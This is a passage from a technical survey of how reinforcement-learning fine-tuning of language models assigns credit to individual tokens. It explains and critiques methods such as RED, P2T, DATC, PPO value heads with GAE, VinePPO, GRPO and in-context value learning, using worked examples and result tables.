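The method can also use a ranking of several texts. Its loss multiplies the probability that the best text is preferred to all the others by the probability that the second-best is preferred to the rest, and so on. With two texts, this is the formula above. In a summarization test, using three texts instead of two raised the average score only slightly, from 32.52 to 32.63.

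### Why a plain sum favours long texts

All the rewards are positive, so every extra token raises the total. If an untrained network gives each token 0.5, a 20-token text gets 10 and a 10-token text gets 5. The network then predicts with 99% confidence that the longer text is better. To correct this, training has to lower the rewards of tokens in long texts, whatever their quality.

Yang and colleagues therefore tested three other ways of combining token rewards. (The SWIFT probe, discussed later, uses a weighted average.) In the formulas below, $T$ is the length of the text, $C$ is the average length of the texts in the comparison, and $\beta$ is a temperature, which they set to 2. The last two columns show the result when every token reward is 0.5 and $C$ is 15.

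| Method | Formula | 10 tokens | 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | $\sum_t r_t$ | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Average | $\frac{C}{T}\sum_t r_t$ | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Soft maximum | $C\beta \log \sum_t \exp(r_t/\beta)$ | 76.6 | 97.4 |
| Soft minimum | $-C\beta \log \sum_t \exp(-r_t/\beta)$ | −61.6 | −82.4 |

The soft maximum should suit texts that depend on a few key words, and the soft minimum should suit texts that a single bad word can spoil. At a temperature of 2, however, neither is close to a real maximum or minimum. Under the soft maximum, for example, a token with a reward of 1 gets only 1.65 times the weight of a token with a reward of 0.

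As printed, both formulas also depend strongly on length. The soft maximum favours long texts even more than the sum does. A text more than 1.65 times as long as its rival always gets the higher result, even if all its token rewards are 0 and all its rival's are 1. The soft minimum favours short texts, though Yang and colleagues describe it as unaffected by length. That would be true if the formula averaged the exponentials instead of adding them.

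### What the learned rewards achieved

The experiments used preferences simulated with automatic metrics instead of human comparisons. One task was to find a five-token prompt that makes a frozen language model classify short texts correctly. The policy trained with a policy gradient that weighted each token by its own reward, plus a term that kept the policy's choices varied. On movie reviews, the resulting prompts reached 92.6% accuracy, compared with 90.5% for RLPrompt, an earlier method that uses one reward per prompt. On news topics, the soft maximum did best, with 83.3% against RLPrompt's 79.7%. Good prompts for news often contained a telling word such as "Tags" or "Category".

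The advantage of token rewards grew with prompt length. For 20-token prompts, accuracy was 80.9% with token rewards and 65.2% with RLPrompt, although Yang and colleagues hadn't tuned either method for long prompts. Both methods did worse than they had with five-token prompts. The long prompts from token rewards mostly repeated words such as "Movie", which is consistent with a rule that doesn't penalize a token for making later tokens redundant.

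The other task was summarizing news articles. Here the policy imitated reference summaries, and each token's share of the total reward set how strongly the policy learned it. The table gives ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap of words with a reference summary, for the small language model T5-small on two datasets:

| Training | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation | 38.88 | 31.79 |
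| Imitation, then PPO | 39.17 | 28.24 |
| Token rewards, average | 40.94 | 33.62 |
| Token rewards, soft minimum | 40.78 | 33.57 |
| Token rewards, sum | 40.70 | 33.27 |
| Token rewards, soft maximum | 39.98 | 32.50 |

Yang and colleagues say the soft maximum did poorly because a few keywords can't make a summary good. The soft maximum's bias toward length may also have contributed. In a separate test with a larger model, 20 people rated summaries of 100 articles on a five-point scale. The average was 3.61 for the new method, 3.17 for imitation followed by PPO, and 3.88 for the reference summaries.

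They also ran the comparison missing from the work on OptAGAN and the text GANs, replacing the token rewards with one learned reward per text. The average of three ROUGE scores fell from 32.63 to 31.69 on CNN/DailyMail and from 23.71 to 22.55 on XSum. This is good evidence that dividing the reward helped, though part of the difference may come from a change in normalization. The token weights of each summary add up to 1, but the version with one reward per text dropped this normalization, so long summaries counted for more.

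A January 2025 follow-up reports larger tests with PPO on Llama models with 8 billion parameters. Llama-3.1 Instruct scored 49.3% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, after training with token rewards, and 36.6% after training with a single reward per answer. The follow-up nevertheless proposes rewarding segments of text, because single tokens may be too small a unit.

### RED: reading the reward model at every token

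An ordinary reward model is a language model with a value head on top. Developers train it with the Bradley–Terry loss on finished texts and use only the head's output at the last token. Since the model processes text from left to right, the same pass also gives an output at every earlier token. Li and colleagues treat these outputs as scores for the unfinished text and reward each token with the change:

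$$\tilde r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{\le t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_{\le t}$ the answer up to token $t$. RUDDER uses the same differences, but its network learns to predict the return after every step, whereas this reward model has learned only to score finished texts. (Zhang describes RED as training a linear probe on the reward model's hidden states. In the paper itself, the existing head supplies all the numbers.)

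With invented outputs for the dog caption, this gives:

| Text so far | Reward model's output | Token reward |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | −0.20 | |
| A | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| A dog | 0.30 | +0.40 |
| A dog sleeps | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| A dog sleeps on | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| A dog sleeps on the | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| A dog sleeps on the sofa | 0.80 | +0.60 |

The token rewards add up to 1.00. Every output between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all of them cancel:

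$$\sum_{t} \tilde r_t = R(x, y) - R(x)$$

This is a telescoping sum. The total differs from the score of 0.80 by the output for the prompt alone, −0.20, so RED is not strictly return-equivalent to the original task. But this difference is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it can't change which answer is best.

Li and colleagues argue that the leftover term is useful because it encourages exploration on prompts with a positive score and caution on the others. In one test, they spread the term evenly over the tokens so that the rewards added up to the original score. The trained policy's average reward fell from 3.475 to 2.772, still above plain PPO's 1.455. But spreading the term evenly has its own flaw, because each token's share then depends on the answer's length.

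### Potential-based shaping

The differences in RED are a case of potential-based shaping, a technique from 1999. A potential $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state, and shaping adds the change in potential to the reward for each step. Without discounting, the new reward is

$$r'_t = r_t + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

RED results from setting the potential of an unfinished text to the reward model's output and the potential of a finished text to zero. The original reward is zero until the last token, so each earlier token gets only the change in the model's output. The last token gets the score minus the model's output for the text before it, as in RED.

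Under shaping, a policy can't increase an answer's total reward by raising the potential early, because it then has less left to gain later. The total depends only on the answer's score and the prompt. Li and colleagues prove the stronger result that shaping leaves every advantage unchanged. The expected future reward from a prefix falls by exactly that prefix's potential, which offsets the term that shaping added.

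The same argument limits what RED can do. In the example, the rewards from "sleeps" onward add up to 0.50, which is the score of 0.80 minus the output of 0.30 before "sleeps". That output was fixed before the policy chose the word. If training weights each token by the sum of the rewards from that token onward, RED only subtracts a baseline, so the average gradient is the same as with the undivided score, however good or bad the outputs are.

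RED can still make the gradient less noisy, and in PPO it can also provide a useful signal while the critic is still poor. PPO usually gives less direct weight to distant rewards and relies on its critic to account for the rest. With the setting Li and colleagues used, a reward 100 tokens away counts directly for only 0.6% of its value. RED instead rewards tokens immediately. Starting the critic from the reward model's outputs would initially have the same effect, because the critic's change from one token to the next would then equal the difference RED uses as a reward.

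### Experiments with RED

Li and colleagues tested RED on three language models, LLaMA-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They compared it with plain PPO and with attention-based credit (ABC), an earlier method that divides the score according to how much attention the reward model pays to each token. For question answering, the reward model's average scores on test prompts were:

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | PPO | PPO with ABC | PPO with RED |
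|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | −1.845 | 1.455 | −0.428 | 3.475 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 2.513 | 3.965 | 2.482 | 5.625 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.014 | 4.155 | not tested | 4.504 |

A higher score from the reward model doesn't guarantee better answers, so GPT-4 also compared each trained model with its starting point. For LLaMA-7B, the version with RED won 59.5% of comparisons and lost 20.5%, while plain PPO won 33.5% and lost 31.5%. The gap between RED and PPO was much smaller for the other two models. Wins exceeded losses by 13.0 percentage points with RED and 12.5 with PPO for LLaMA3-8B, and by 5.0 points with RED and 6.5 with PPO for Qwen2.5-7B. When GPT-4 compared the two methods directly, though, RED beat PPO by 33.0% to 19.5% for LLaMA-7B and by 41.0% to 29.0% for LLaMA3-8B.

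ABC did worse than plain PPO here, and for LLaMA3-8B it ended slightly below the starting model. Li and colleagues suspect that attention doesn't reflect what raises the reward model's score. ABC may also have done worse because it takes its attention weights from the finished text. Changing the ending therefore changes the shares given to earlier tokens, so the cancellation that protects RED doesn't apply.

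The evidence against ABC comes from a competing method's paper, and it is less clear for summarizing Reddit posts. With LLaMA-7B, ABC again had a lower reward than PPO (0.151 against 0.218), but GPT-4 preferred ABC's summaries to the starting model's in 60.5% of cases, compared with 56.5% for PPO's. RED reached a reward of 0.222 and a win rate of 65.5%. With LLaMA3-8B, all three methods won about 79% of comparisons. Qwen2.5-7B gained more from RED: its reward rose from 0.623 to 1.668 and its win rate from 61.5% to 67.0%.

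In the safety experiments, one reward model scored helpfulness and another scored harm, and RED divided each score separately. When the balance between the two was adjusted during training, LLaMA3-8B's helpfulness score rose from 15.36 to 16.57, and its share of safe answers rose from 51.6% to 57.3%. But with a fixed balance and RLOO, a method that replaces the critic with the average score of other answers, LLaMA-7B became more helpful while its share of safe answers fell from 44.2% to 37.0%.

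### Scores for unfinished texts

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the scores of finished texts. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a reward model trained with this loss may give arbitrary scores to unfinished texts. For example, a model could fit every preference while outputting zero until the last token. RED would then assign the whole reward to the last token, a solution that fitting a sum of token rewards also allows.

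*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* covers a different use of reward models, in which a language model uses their scores to choose each next token as it writes. An arbitrary score can then directly cause the model to choose the wrong token. The paper proposes training the reward model on unfinished texts too, and labeling each one as better or worse according to the finished text it came from.

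*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) instead gives an unfinished text the score of its best possible completion. An added training rule makes a prefix's score match the score after its best next token. Differences between such scores would not mean the same thing as an advantage. The best next token would always get zero and every other token a negative number, since no token can improve on the best completion already possible.

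As one of two pieces of evidence that RED's token rewards are sound, Li and colleagues showed 20 people ten answers each, along with the token rewards, and the participants judged 97% of them reasonable. But the participants only had to consider the most important words, and the study included no shuffled or random rewards for comparison, so it's unclear how many bad token rewards they would have rejected.

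In the other test, they added random noise to every token reward and subtracted the total noise from the last one. RED still beat plain PPO when the noise was as large as the normal variation between token rewards. This shows that RED tolerates errors, but not that the token rewards are right, because the noise almost entirely cancels, as the outputs do. For any token, the sum of later rewards changes only by the noise on earlier tokens, which was already fixed by then.

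### Credit from the reward model's gradient

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, also use an existing reward model without further training, but avoid most scores for unfinished texts. Their method, P2T, asks how much the score would change if a neutral token took the place of one token. Testing every token separately would take one run of the reward model per token. They estimate all the changes together from the gradient of the score:

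$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} R^{\top}\left(e_i - e_{\varnothing}\right)$$

Here $e_i$ is the token's embedding and $e_{\varnothing}$ is the neutral token's embedding. The estimate needs only one forward and one backward pass through the reward model. It assumes that the score changes linearly between the two embeddings, which is a strong assumption for a deep network. It also measures how sensitive the reward model is to replacing a token in the finished text with the neutral token, whereas an advantage depends on what the policy would have written after choosing a different token.

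P2T works with a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, so the score at the end of a step is one the model has learned to give. Every token in the step gets the full step score $R_s$ plus a bonus in proportion to the size of its influence:

$$r_i = R_s\left(1 + \eta\,\frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j |I_j|}\right)$$

Suppose a step with a score of 0.8 has three tokens with influences of 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1. With the default $\eta = 0.5$, their rewards are 1.04, 0.92 and 0.84. The second token made the step worse but gets a larger reward than the third, which made it slightly better. The rewards add up to 2.80, so they aren't shares of the score, and the guarantee for potential-based shaping doesn't cover them. Wu and colleagues tried a version that keeps the signs, but it worked less well.

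They added these rewards to the usual weights in GRPO and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems. The average accuracy on seven benchmarks was:

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 48.0% |
| With step scores | 50.6% |
| With step scores and P2T, signed | 52.6% |
| With step scores and P2T, unsigned | 53.8% |

More than half of the gain therefore came from treating tokens within a step differently. That is surprisingly large, because the bonuses of a whole step add up to only half of one token's step score. In a step of 50 tokens, the average bonus is 1% of a token's step score, so the effect must depend on a few tokens with very high influence. Accuracy also depended on the reward model, ranging from 50.0% to 53.8% across three models, and on the neutral token. Using the marker that ends a reply as the neutral token reduced accuracy to 50.3%, slightly below the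 result with step scores alone.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, add the policy's own probabilities to this approach. Their method, DATC, computes two directions for the logits at each position. One direction, $g_t$, would raise the reward model's score according to its gradient, and the other, $k_t$, would make the sampled token more probable. The dot product

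$$d_t = g_t \cdot k_t$$

is large if making the token more probable should also raise the score. Suppose there are only two options, and the gradient predicts that the sampled one scores 0.8 higher. If the policy gave it a probability of 0.5, $d_t$ is 0.20. If the policy gave it 0.9, $d_t$ is only 0.014, because there is little left to learn. In a text that did better than others for the same prompt, tokens with a high $d_t$ get a larger weight, and in a worse text those with a low $d_t$ do. The weights stay between 0.25 and 4 and average 1.

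Hu and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen3-14B-Base, trained to follow general instructions. The AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores are the percentage of wins against reference answers, as judged by GPT-4.1. The last column shows the results from seven people who chose the best of four answers to each of 120 prompts.

| Method | Reward model's score | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Prompts won with human judges |
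|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 10.87 | 37.4 | 28.5 | 20 |
| GRPO with RED | 6.14 | 13.2 | 22.3 | 4 |
| GRPO with P2T | 10.96 | 36.4 | 29.7 | 18 |
| DATC | 13.35 | 49.6 | 39.3 | 78 |
| DATC, weights shuffled | 10.73 | 32.6 | 27.0 | not tested |

RED did much worse than giving all tokens the same weight. Arbitrary scores for unfinished texts could explain this, but only if something also broke the cancellation, for example if each token's weight was only its own score difference rather than the sum of all later differences. Hu and colleagues barely describe how they added RED to GRPO, which has no critic and normally uses no token rewards. P2T performed about as well as GRPO, whereas its gains were much larger in mathematics, where it had a process reward model.

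The last row shows the result of the shuffling test, which Tirotta and Lodi didn't report for OptAGAN's head. When the same weights were put on the wrong tokens, all of DATC's advantage disappeared. The advantage also depends on the starting model. When Hu and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-14B, DATC raised the AlpacaEval result only from 72.8 to 73.7, which is less than the variation between DATC's training runs. DATC added 6% to 9% to the computing time, and it requires a reward model that splits text into the same tokens as the policy.

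## PPO value heads: predicting the final reward from each prefix

RED takes its scores for unfinished texts from a reward model trained to score only finished ones, so those scores may be arbitrary. PPO's value head avoids this problem because it is trained to predict, from every prefix, the reward that the finished text received. It is the most common per-token head in language-model training. Its standard form goes back to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), in which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue passages from novels in a cheerful or descriptive style and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts.

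### The head in Ziegler's code

People picked the best of four texts, a reward model learned from their choices, and PPO trained the policy on two million generated texts. The reward for a text $y$ written for a prompt $x$ was

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ the policy and $\rho$ the language model before fine-tuning. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the original model, into text that the reward model can't judge. Since the logarithm of a text's probability is a sum over its tokens, each token has a penalty of its own. With $\beta = 0.1$, the setting for news summaries, a token costs about 0.07 if the policy gives it a probability of 0.5 and the original model gives it 0.25. The value of a prefix is then the expected score minus the penalties still to come, and Lambert describes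 this as the usual practice. The examples below leave the penalties out.

*The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (ICLR Blogposts) documents the value head in the code that Ziegler's team released. The head is a linear layer on the policy's hidden states that outputs one number for each token of the prompt and the text. Its weights and bias start at zero, so it initially predicts zero for every token, while the reward model's head starts from random weights. The code does not discount rewards.

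Later systems usually give the head its own copy of the language model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists both separate and shared networks, along with a variant of the head that has a middle layer of 256 numbers. A shared network saves memory, but the policy and the value predictions then compete for the same weights. Ziegler and colleagues ran into a similar conflict when they tried, without success, to train the reward model and the policy as one network. They had at most 60,000 human judgements for training the reward model, but two million texts for training the policy.

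### One target for every prefix

If a text gets a single score $R$ at the end, the head's loss for that text is

$$\mathcal{L}_V = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \frac{1}{2}\left(V(s_t) - R\right)^2,$$

where $V(s_t)$ is the output for the prefix at position $t$. The caption "A dog sleeps on the sofa" scored 0.80, so the target is 0.80 after "A", after "A dog" and after every later word. Another caption may also begin with "A dog sleeps" and score only 0.10, which makes 0.10 a second target for the same prefix. With enough captions, the best output is the value of the prefix, as with RUDDER's forecasts.

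OptAGAN has the same kind of head, and Tirotta and Lodi cite Ziegler's paper, but they trained the head to output shares of the score. Its outputs should therefore add up to the score, whereas in PPO each output should equal the score. If a head outputs 0.80, the caption's score, at each of the six words, PPO's loss is zero, but in OptAGAN the outputs add up to 4.80, which is 4.00 too high. If the head outputs 0.133 at each word, it has no error in OptAGAN, but in PPO every output is 0.67 too low.

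Fitting every prefix separately removes the ambiguity of fitting a sum, because each prefix has only one value. That value is still hard to learn, because all 1,000 prefixes of a 1,000-token answer have the same target. Manvi and colleagues point out that prefixes therefore get nearly identical supervision even though some are much closer to a solution than others.

### Generalized advantage estimation

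PPO needs a weight for each token, and the usual way to get one from the head's outputs is generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the method of Schulman and colleagues. It starts from the change in value at each token,

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward that arrives with token $t$. For a text with one score, $r_t$ is zero until the last token, which gets $R - V(s_T)$ because nothing is left to predict afterwards. The weight of a token adds later changes to its own, each multiplied by another factor of $\lambda$:

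$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Suppose a model has to calculate 6 × 7 and writes four tokens: "48", "no", "42" and the end token. The answer is correct and gets a reward of 1. With invented values, the weights are:

| Token | Value before | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.90 | −0.60 | −0.33 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
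| no | 0.30 | +0.40 | +0.54 | +0.68 | +0.70 |
| 42 | 0.70 | +0.25 | +0.28 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| End | 0.95 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |

The calculation starts at the end token and works backwards. The end token gets the final reward of 1 minus the predicted 0.95, which is 0.05. Each earlier token gets its own change in predicted reward plus λ, here also 0.95, times the result for the next token. So "42" gets 0.25 + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.30, "No" gets 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.30, or about 0.68, and "48" gets −0.60 + 0.95 × 0.68, or about 0.05.

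At λ = 0 the weight is just the change in value, so the wrong number, "48", gets −0.60. At λ = 1 the intermediate values cancel, leaving $R - V(s_t)$, so the head supplies only a baseline. "48" then gets 1 − 0.90 = +0.10 because this answer recovered. The value of 0.30 after "48" means that only 30% of such answers recover, and the other 70% give it 0 − 0.90 = −0.90. The average is −0.60, as at λ = 0, but training has to sample many answers to reach it.

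A wrong value does far more damage at λ = 0 than at λ = 1. If the head outputs 0.90 instead of 0.30 after the mistaken "48", then at λ = 0 that token gets a weight of zero and the correction, "no", gets −0.20. Training would then discourage the model from correcting itself, and more samples wouldn't help. At λ = 1, the same error doesn't change the weight of "48". It lowers the weight of the next token by 0.60, whichever token the policy picks, so it only adds noise.

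Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default for language models. If the head outputs zero everywhere, as it does in Ziegler's code at the start of training, this setting gives the last token the whole score and each earlier token 5% less than the one after it. In a continuation of 24 tokens, the length in Ziegler's style tasks, the first token gets 31% of the score.

### VinePPO: checking the value network against sampled values

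*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) tested whether PPO's value network learns the right values. The tests used two language models trained on mathematical text, RhoMath (1.1 billion parameters) and DeepSeekMath (7 billion), and two sets of problems, GSM8K (grade school) and MATH (high-school competitions). Each model learned first from worked solutions and then through PPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The value network was separate from the policy and the same size.

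To measure true values, they cut the solutions into steps of about one line each, had the policy complete the solution 256 times from each step, and used the share of correct answers as the value. The standard error of that share is at most 0.03, so it is a much better reference than Manvi and colleagues' eight completions.

For DeepSeekMath on MATH, the value network often gave high values to hopeless prefixes and low values to promising ones. Kazemnejad and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of the measured value. Few of the network's predictions were correct at first, rising to 65% by the end of training. Their proposed replacement, averaging nine completions, was correct for 70% to 90% of prefixes throughout. That is high for nine completions, because if the true value is 0.50, the closest averages they can give are 4/9 and 5/9, which are both more than 0.05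 away. Most prefixes must therefore have had values close to 0 or 1, which are easier to predict, and even at its best the network was wrong on about a third of prefixes.

The ranking test is more directly relevant to assigning credit. The policy wrote five possible next steps from one prefix, and the test measured how often the network gave its highest output to the step with the highest measured value. For most of training, the network did little better than the 20% expected by chance, and it improved only slightly. The sampled averages picked the best step much more often.

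The network's predictions explained 70% to 90% of the variance in values, so it looked well trained by this common measure. Both findings can be true. Much of the variance is probably between easy and hard problems, and a network can explain that part by distinguishing hard problems from easy ones, without identifying which step of a solution went wrong.

The network's error also grew toward the end of the solutions, although a nearly finished solution should be easier to judge. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the network can rely on memory for early steps, which resemble the training data, but that later steps vary too much for that. The ordinary critic that Manvi and colleagues tested did best near the end, so the increase in error may depend on the setup.

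### Sampling the values instead

VinePPO removes the value network and estimates the value of each step's prefix with $K$ completions from the current policy:

$$\hat V(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k)$$

Here $\eta_k$ is the $k$-th completion, and $K$ is normally nine. VinePPO weights every token in a step by the difference between the average scores of completions sampled before and after that step. SeqGAN also averaged the scores of completions, but used the average itself as the weight.

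In one example, the task is to find $g(4)$ given $f(x) = 2x - 3$ and $g(f(x)) = 5 - 4x$. The solver should find the $x$ for which $f(x) = 4$, but the model proposes to calculate $f(4)$. That step gets −0.6, and the steps after it get zero because the solution has already failed. In another example, two routine, correct lines of a fraction problem get −0.3 and +0.4. Sampling noise could produce such scores. If the true value is 0.5 before and after a step, the difference between two averages of nine completions has a standard deviation of 0.24.

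Kazemnejad and colleagues compared VinePPO with PPO, two methods that have no critic (GRPO and RLOO), and two simpler methods. VinePPO had the highest test accuracy for both models on both datasets, with larger gains on MATH. PPO brought DeepSeekMath to 42.8% on MATH. VinePPO's accuracy also rose as $K$ increased from one to three to nine. PPO's training broke down, but VinePPO's didn't, when the policy sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which makes its solutions more varied.

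The completions make each training step slower, but VinePPO needs fewer steps and no memory for a critic. For the 7-billion model, the critic and the data for updating it take up 112 gigabytes. The last two columns compare how much PPO and VinePPO needed to reach PPO's best accuracy:

| Model | PPO, seconds per step | VinePPO, seconds per step | Reduction in steps | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
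| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 | 380 | 9-fold | 3.0-fold |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 | 583 | 2.8-fold | 1.5-fold |

The figures for the smaller model aren't quite consistent, because taking one-ninth as many training steps, each 4.75 times as long, would make training only 1.9 times faster. The solutions were also short, at most 1,024 tokens. For an answer of 10,000 tokens in 100 steps, sampling nine completions from each step, at an average of 5,000 tokens each, would generate 4.5 million tokens, 450 times the length of the answer.

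Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute the gain to more accurate values, since they left PPO's other settings unchanged. But VinePPO also uses its values differently. It weights each step by that step's change in value, as GAE does at λ = 0. For PPO, they had tried λ between 0.95 and 1 and found that 1 worked best, so PPO's value network supplied only a baseline. VinePPO therefore relies on its values much more than PPO does, in addition to having more accurate ones. Testing VinePPO with λ = 1 would have separated the two effects.

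### Group averages in place of a critic

Many developers had already given up the critic. GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper and later used for its reasoning model R1, samples a group of answers to each prompt and gives every token of answer $i$ the weight

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

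If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each token of a correct answer gets +1.73, and each token of a wrong answer gets −0.58.

Lambert gives two reasons for the change. Nobody has established good practices for training a value function on top of a language model, and without a value function, training has to keep two copies of the model in memory instead of three. Sampling several answers to a prompt is also easy with a language model, whereas a robot can't easily return to the same starting position repeatedly.

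VinePPO's results suggest another reason for dropping the critic. If PPO works best at λ = 1, each token's weight is the reward minus a baseline, as in GRPO before it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. PPO's baseline varies from token to token, unlike GRPO's, but this doesn't change the average gradient. In that case, dropping the critic sacrifices some noise reduction but no real credit assignment to individual tokens.

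GRPO's mean includes the answer's own reward, which seems to break the rule that a baseline may not depend on the sampled tokens. RLOO avoids this by averaging only the other answers' rewards. Lambert shows that, without the division by the standard deviation, RLOO's weights are GRPO's multiplied by $G/(G-1)$. For a correct answer in the example, GRPO without the division gives 0.75, and RLOO gives 1 − 1/7 = 0.857, which equals 0.75 × 8/7. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect, because it strengthens the updates for prompts where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. If only one of the eight answers were correct, its weight would rise from 1.73 to 2.65.

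### Giving the critic a better start

Other researchers kept the critic and tried to improve it before PPO started. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), a study of what makes PPO stable, first trained only the critic, until its loss was close to zero, and then let the policy start learning, which made training more stable. Starting the critic from the reward model or from the fine-tuned language model led to similar final results and mainly affected stability early in training. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the training of a family of open models, started the critic from a general reward model.

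A value loss near zero on the training texts may mean that the critic has memorized how they ended. The first words of an answer rarely determine its reward, so even the best possible forecast from those words has some error.

Pretraining alone doesn't make a critic good enough to assign credit either. Manvi and colleagues pretrained an ordinary critic on a large collection of answers and then used it in PPO. At λ = 0.99, the policy improved about as much as with GRPO. At λ = 0, where the weights depend entirely on the critic, most of that improvement disappeared.

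### A critic that reads other answers to the same prompt

Manvi and colleagues trace the problem to what an ordinary critic has to infer from the prompt and the text so far. Whether a half-finished solution will succeed depends on which final answer counts as correct and on what this policy tends to do next, including how often it detects its own mistakes. Their method, in-context value learning (ICVL), gives the critic evidence about both by including in its input other answers by the same policy to the same prompt, together with their rewards.

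Suppose the critic is given 31 other answers to a counting problem. Twenty end in 12 and have a reward of 1, and eleven end in 18 and have a reward of 0. The average reward, 0.65, is a good estimate of the value before the first token. If the answer being evaluated has just used a formula that appears only in the answers ending in 18, its value should drop at that point. The critic can predict this drop by comparing texts, without solving the problem.

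For a group of $g$ answers, the loss is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{g}\sum_{t}\left(V\left(s_t^{(i)}, \mathcal{I}^{-i}\right) - R^{(i)}\right)^2,$$

where $\mathcal{I}^{-i}$ contains all the answers and rewards in the group except answer $i$. Apart from this extra input, it is the ordinary value loss. In the experiments, where every reward was 0 or 1, Manvi and colleagues replaced the squared error with cross-entropy. It charges $-\log V$ for a correct answer and $-\log(1-V)$ for a wrong one. Both losses are smallest when $V$ is the probability of success.

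The critic is a full language model, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters. It predicts values using part of its existing output layer rather than a new head. The policy wrote 32 answers of up to 32,000 tokens to each training problem, and the critic learned to predict values for 24 of them at once.

Training the critic with the other answers in view led to a lower loss than training it with no context or with the correct final answer. The loss was roughly proportional to $k^{-0.16}$, where $k$ is the number of answers. Doubling the number of answers therefore lowers the loss by about 10%, and going from one answer to 32 lowers it by about 43%.

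### Why the critic must not see the answer it judges

If the critic's context includes the full text of the answer and its reward, the loss trains the critic to return the reward at every position. Every token then gets a weight of zero, as the first section explained. Setting λ to 0 doesn't help, because the change in value from one token to the next is also zero.

Manvi and colleagues therefore require the extra information to be independent of the next token, given the prefix. Other answers to the same prompt meet this condition because the policy generated them separately. A critic that modeled the scoring rule and the policy perfectly would predict no better with these answers, so they only make up for what the critic hasn't learned.

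To test the condition, they trained three critics that differed only in the extra information. They measured the training loss and how well the outputs on new texts correlated, token by token, with those of the ICVL critic:

| Extra information | Training loss | Correlation with ICVL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.087 | 0.569 |
| Correct final answer | 0.075 | 0.704 |
| The judged answer and its reward | 0.000 | 0.000 |

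The correlation is zero because the reward is constant within one text and so can't follow values that rise and fall. The paper describes all three critics as trained on the same low-noise targets, apparently the ICVL critic's outputs. But a critic that returns the reward could not match such targets exactly, so a loss of zero suggests that the targets were the rewards, at least for the third critic. The argument against including the judged answer follows from the loss and doesn't depend on which targets were used.

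The comparison also uses another critic's outputs as its standard. The check against sampled completions, which the first section described, is better evidence for the method itself. The errors were:

| Part of the answer | Ordinary critic | ICVL |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Middle third | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Last third | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Whether or not these figures are squared errors, ICVL cut the error by more than half in all three parts. In one of the paper's examples, the critic's value falls as soon as the policy writes that $\cos\beta - \sin\beta$ equals 1/2 instead of 0, long before the wrong final answer appears.

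### Training a policy with the in-context critic

Manvi and colleagues then trained the same Qwen3 model as a policy on 1,024 answers, one for each of 1,024 problems that the model solved some of the time. They computed all the values once, in advance, with a fixed critic. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four sets of mathematics problems:

| Training | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | GSM8K |
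|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 72.4 | 45.6 | 80.9 |
| GRPO | 19.0 | 79.6 | 58.1 | 85.0 |
| PPO, ordinary critic, λ = 0.99 | 17.3 | 78.9 | 55.1 | 83.8 |
| PPO, ICVL, λ = 0.99 | 16.6 | 79.8 | 57.4 | 83.5 |
| PPO, ordinary critic, λ = 0 | 11.5 | 71.5 | 47.8 | 80.4 |
| PPO, ICVL, λ = 0 | 29.3 | 84.7 | 70.3 | 86.9 |

Better values made little difference at λ = 0.99 but a very large difference at λ = 0, where the ordinary critic left the policy about as good as it had started. This supports the suspicion that VinePPO's gain needed both accurate values and a rule that relies on them.

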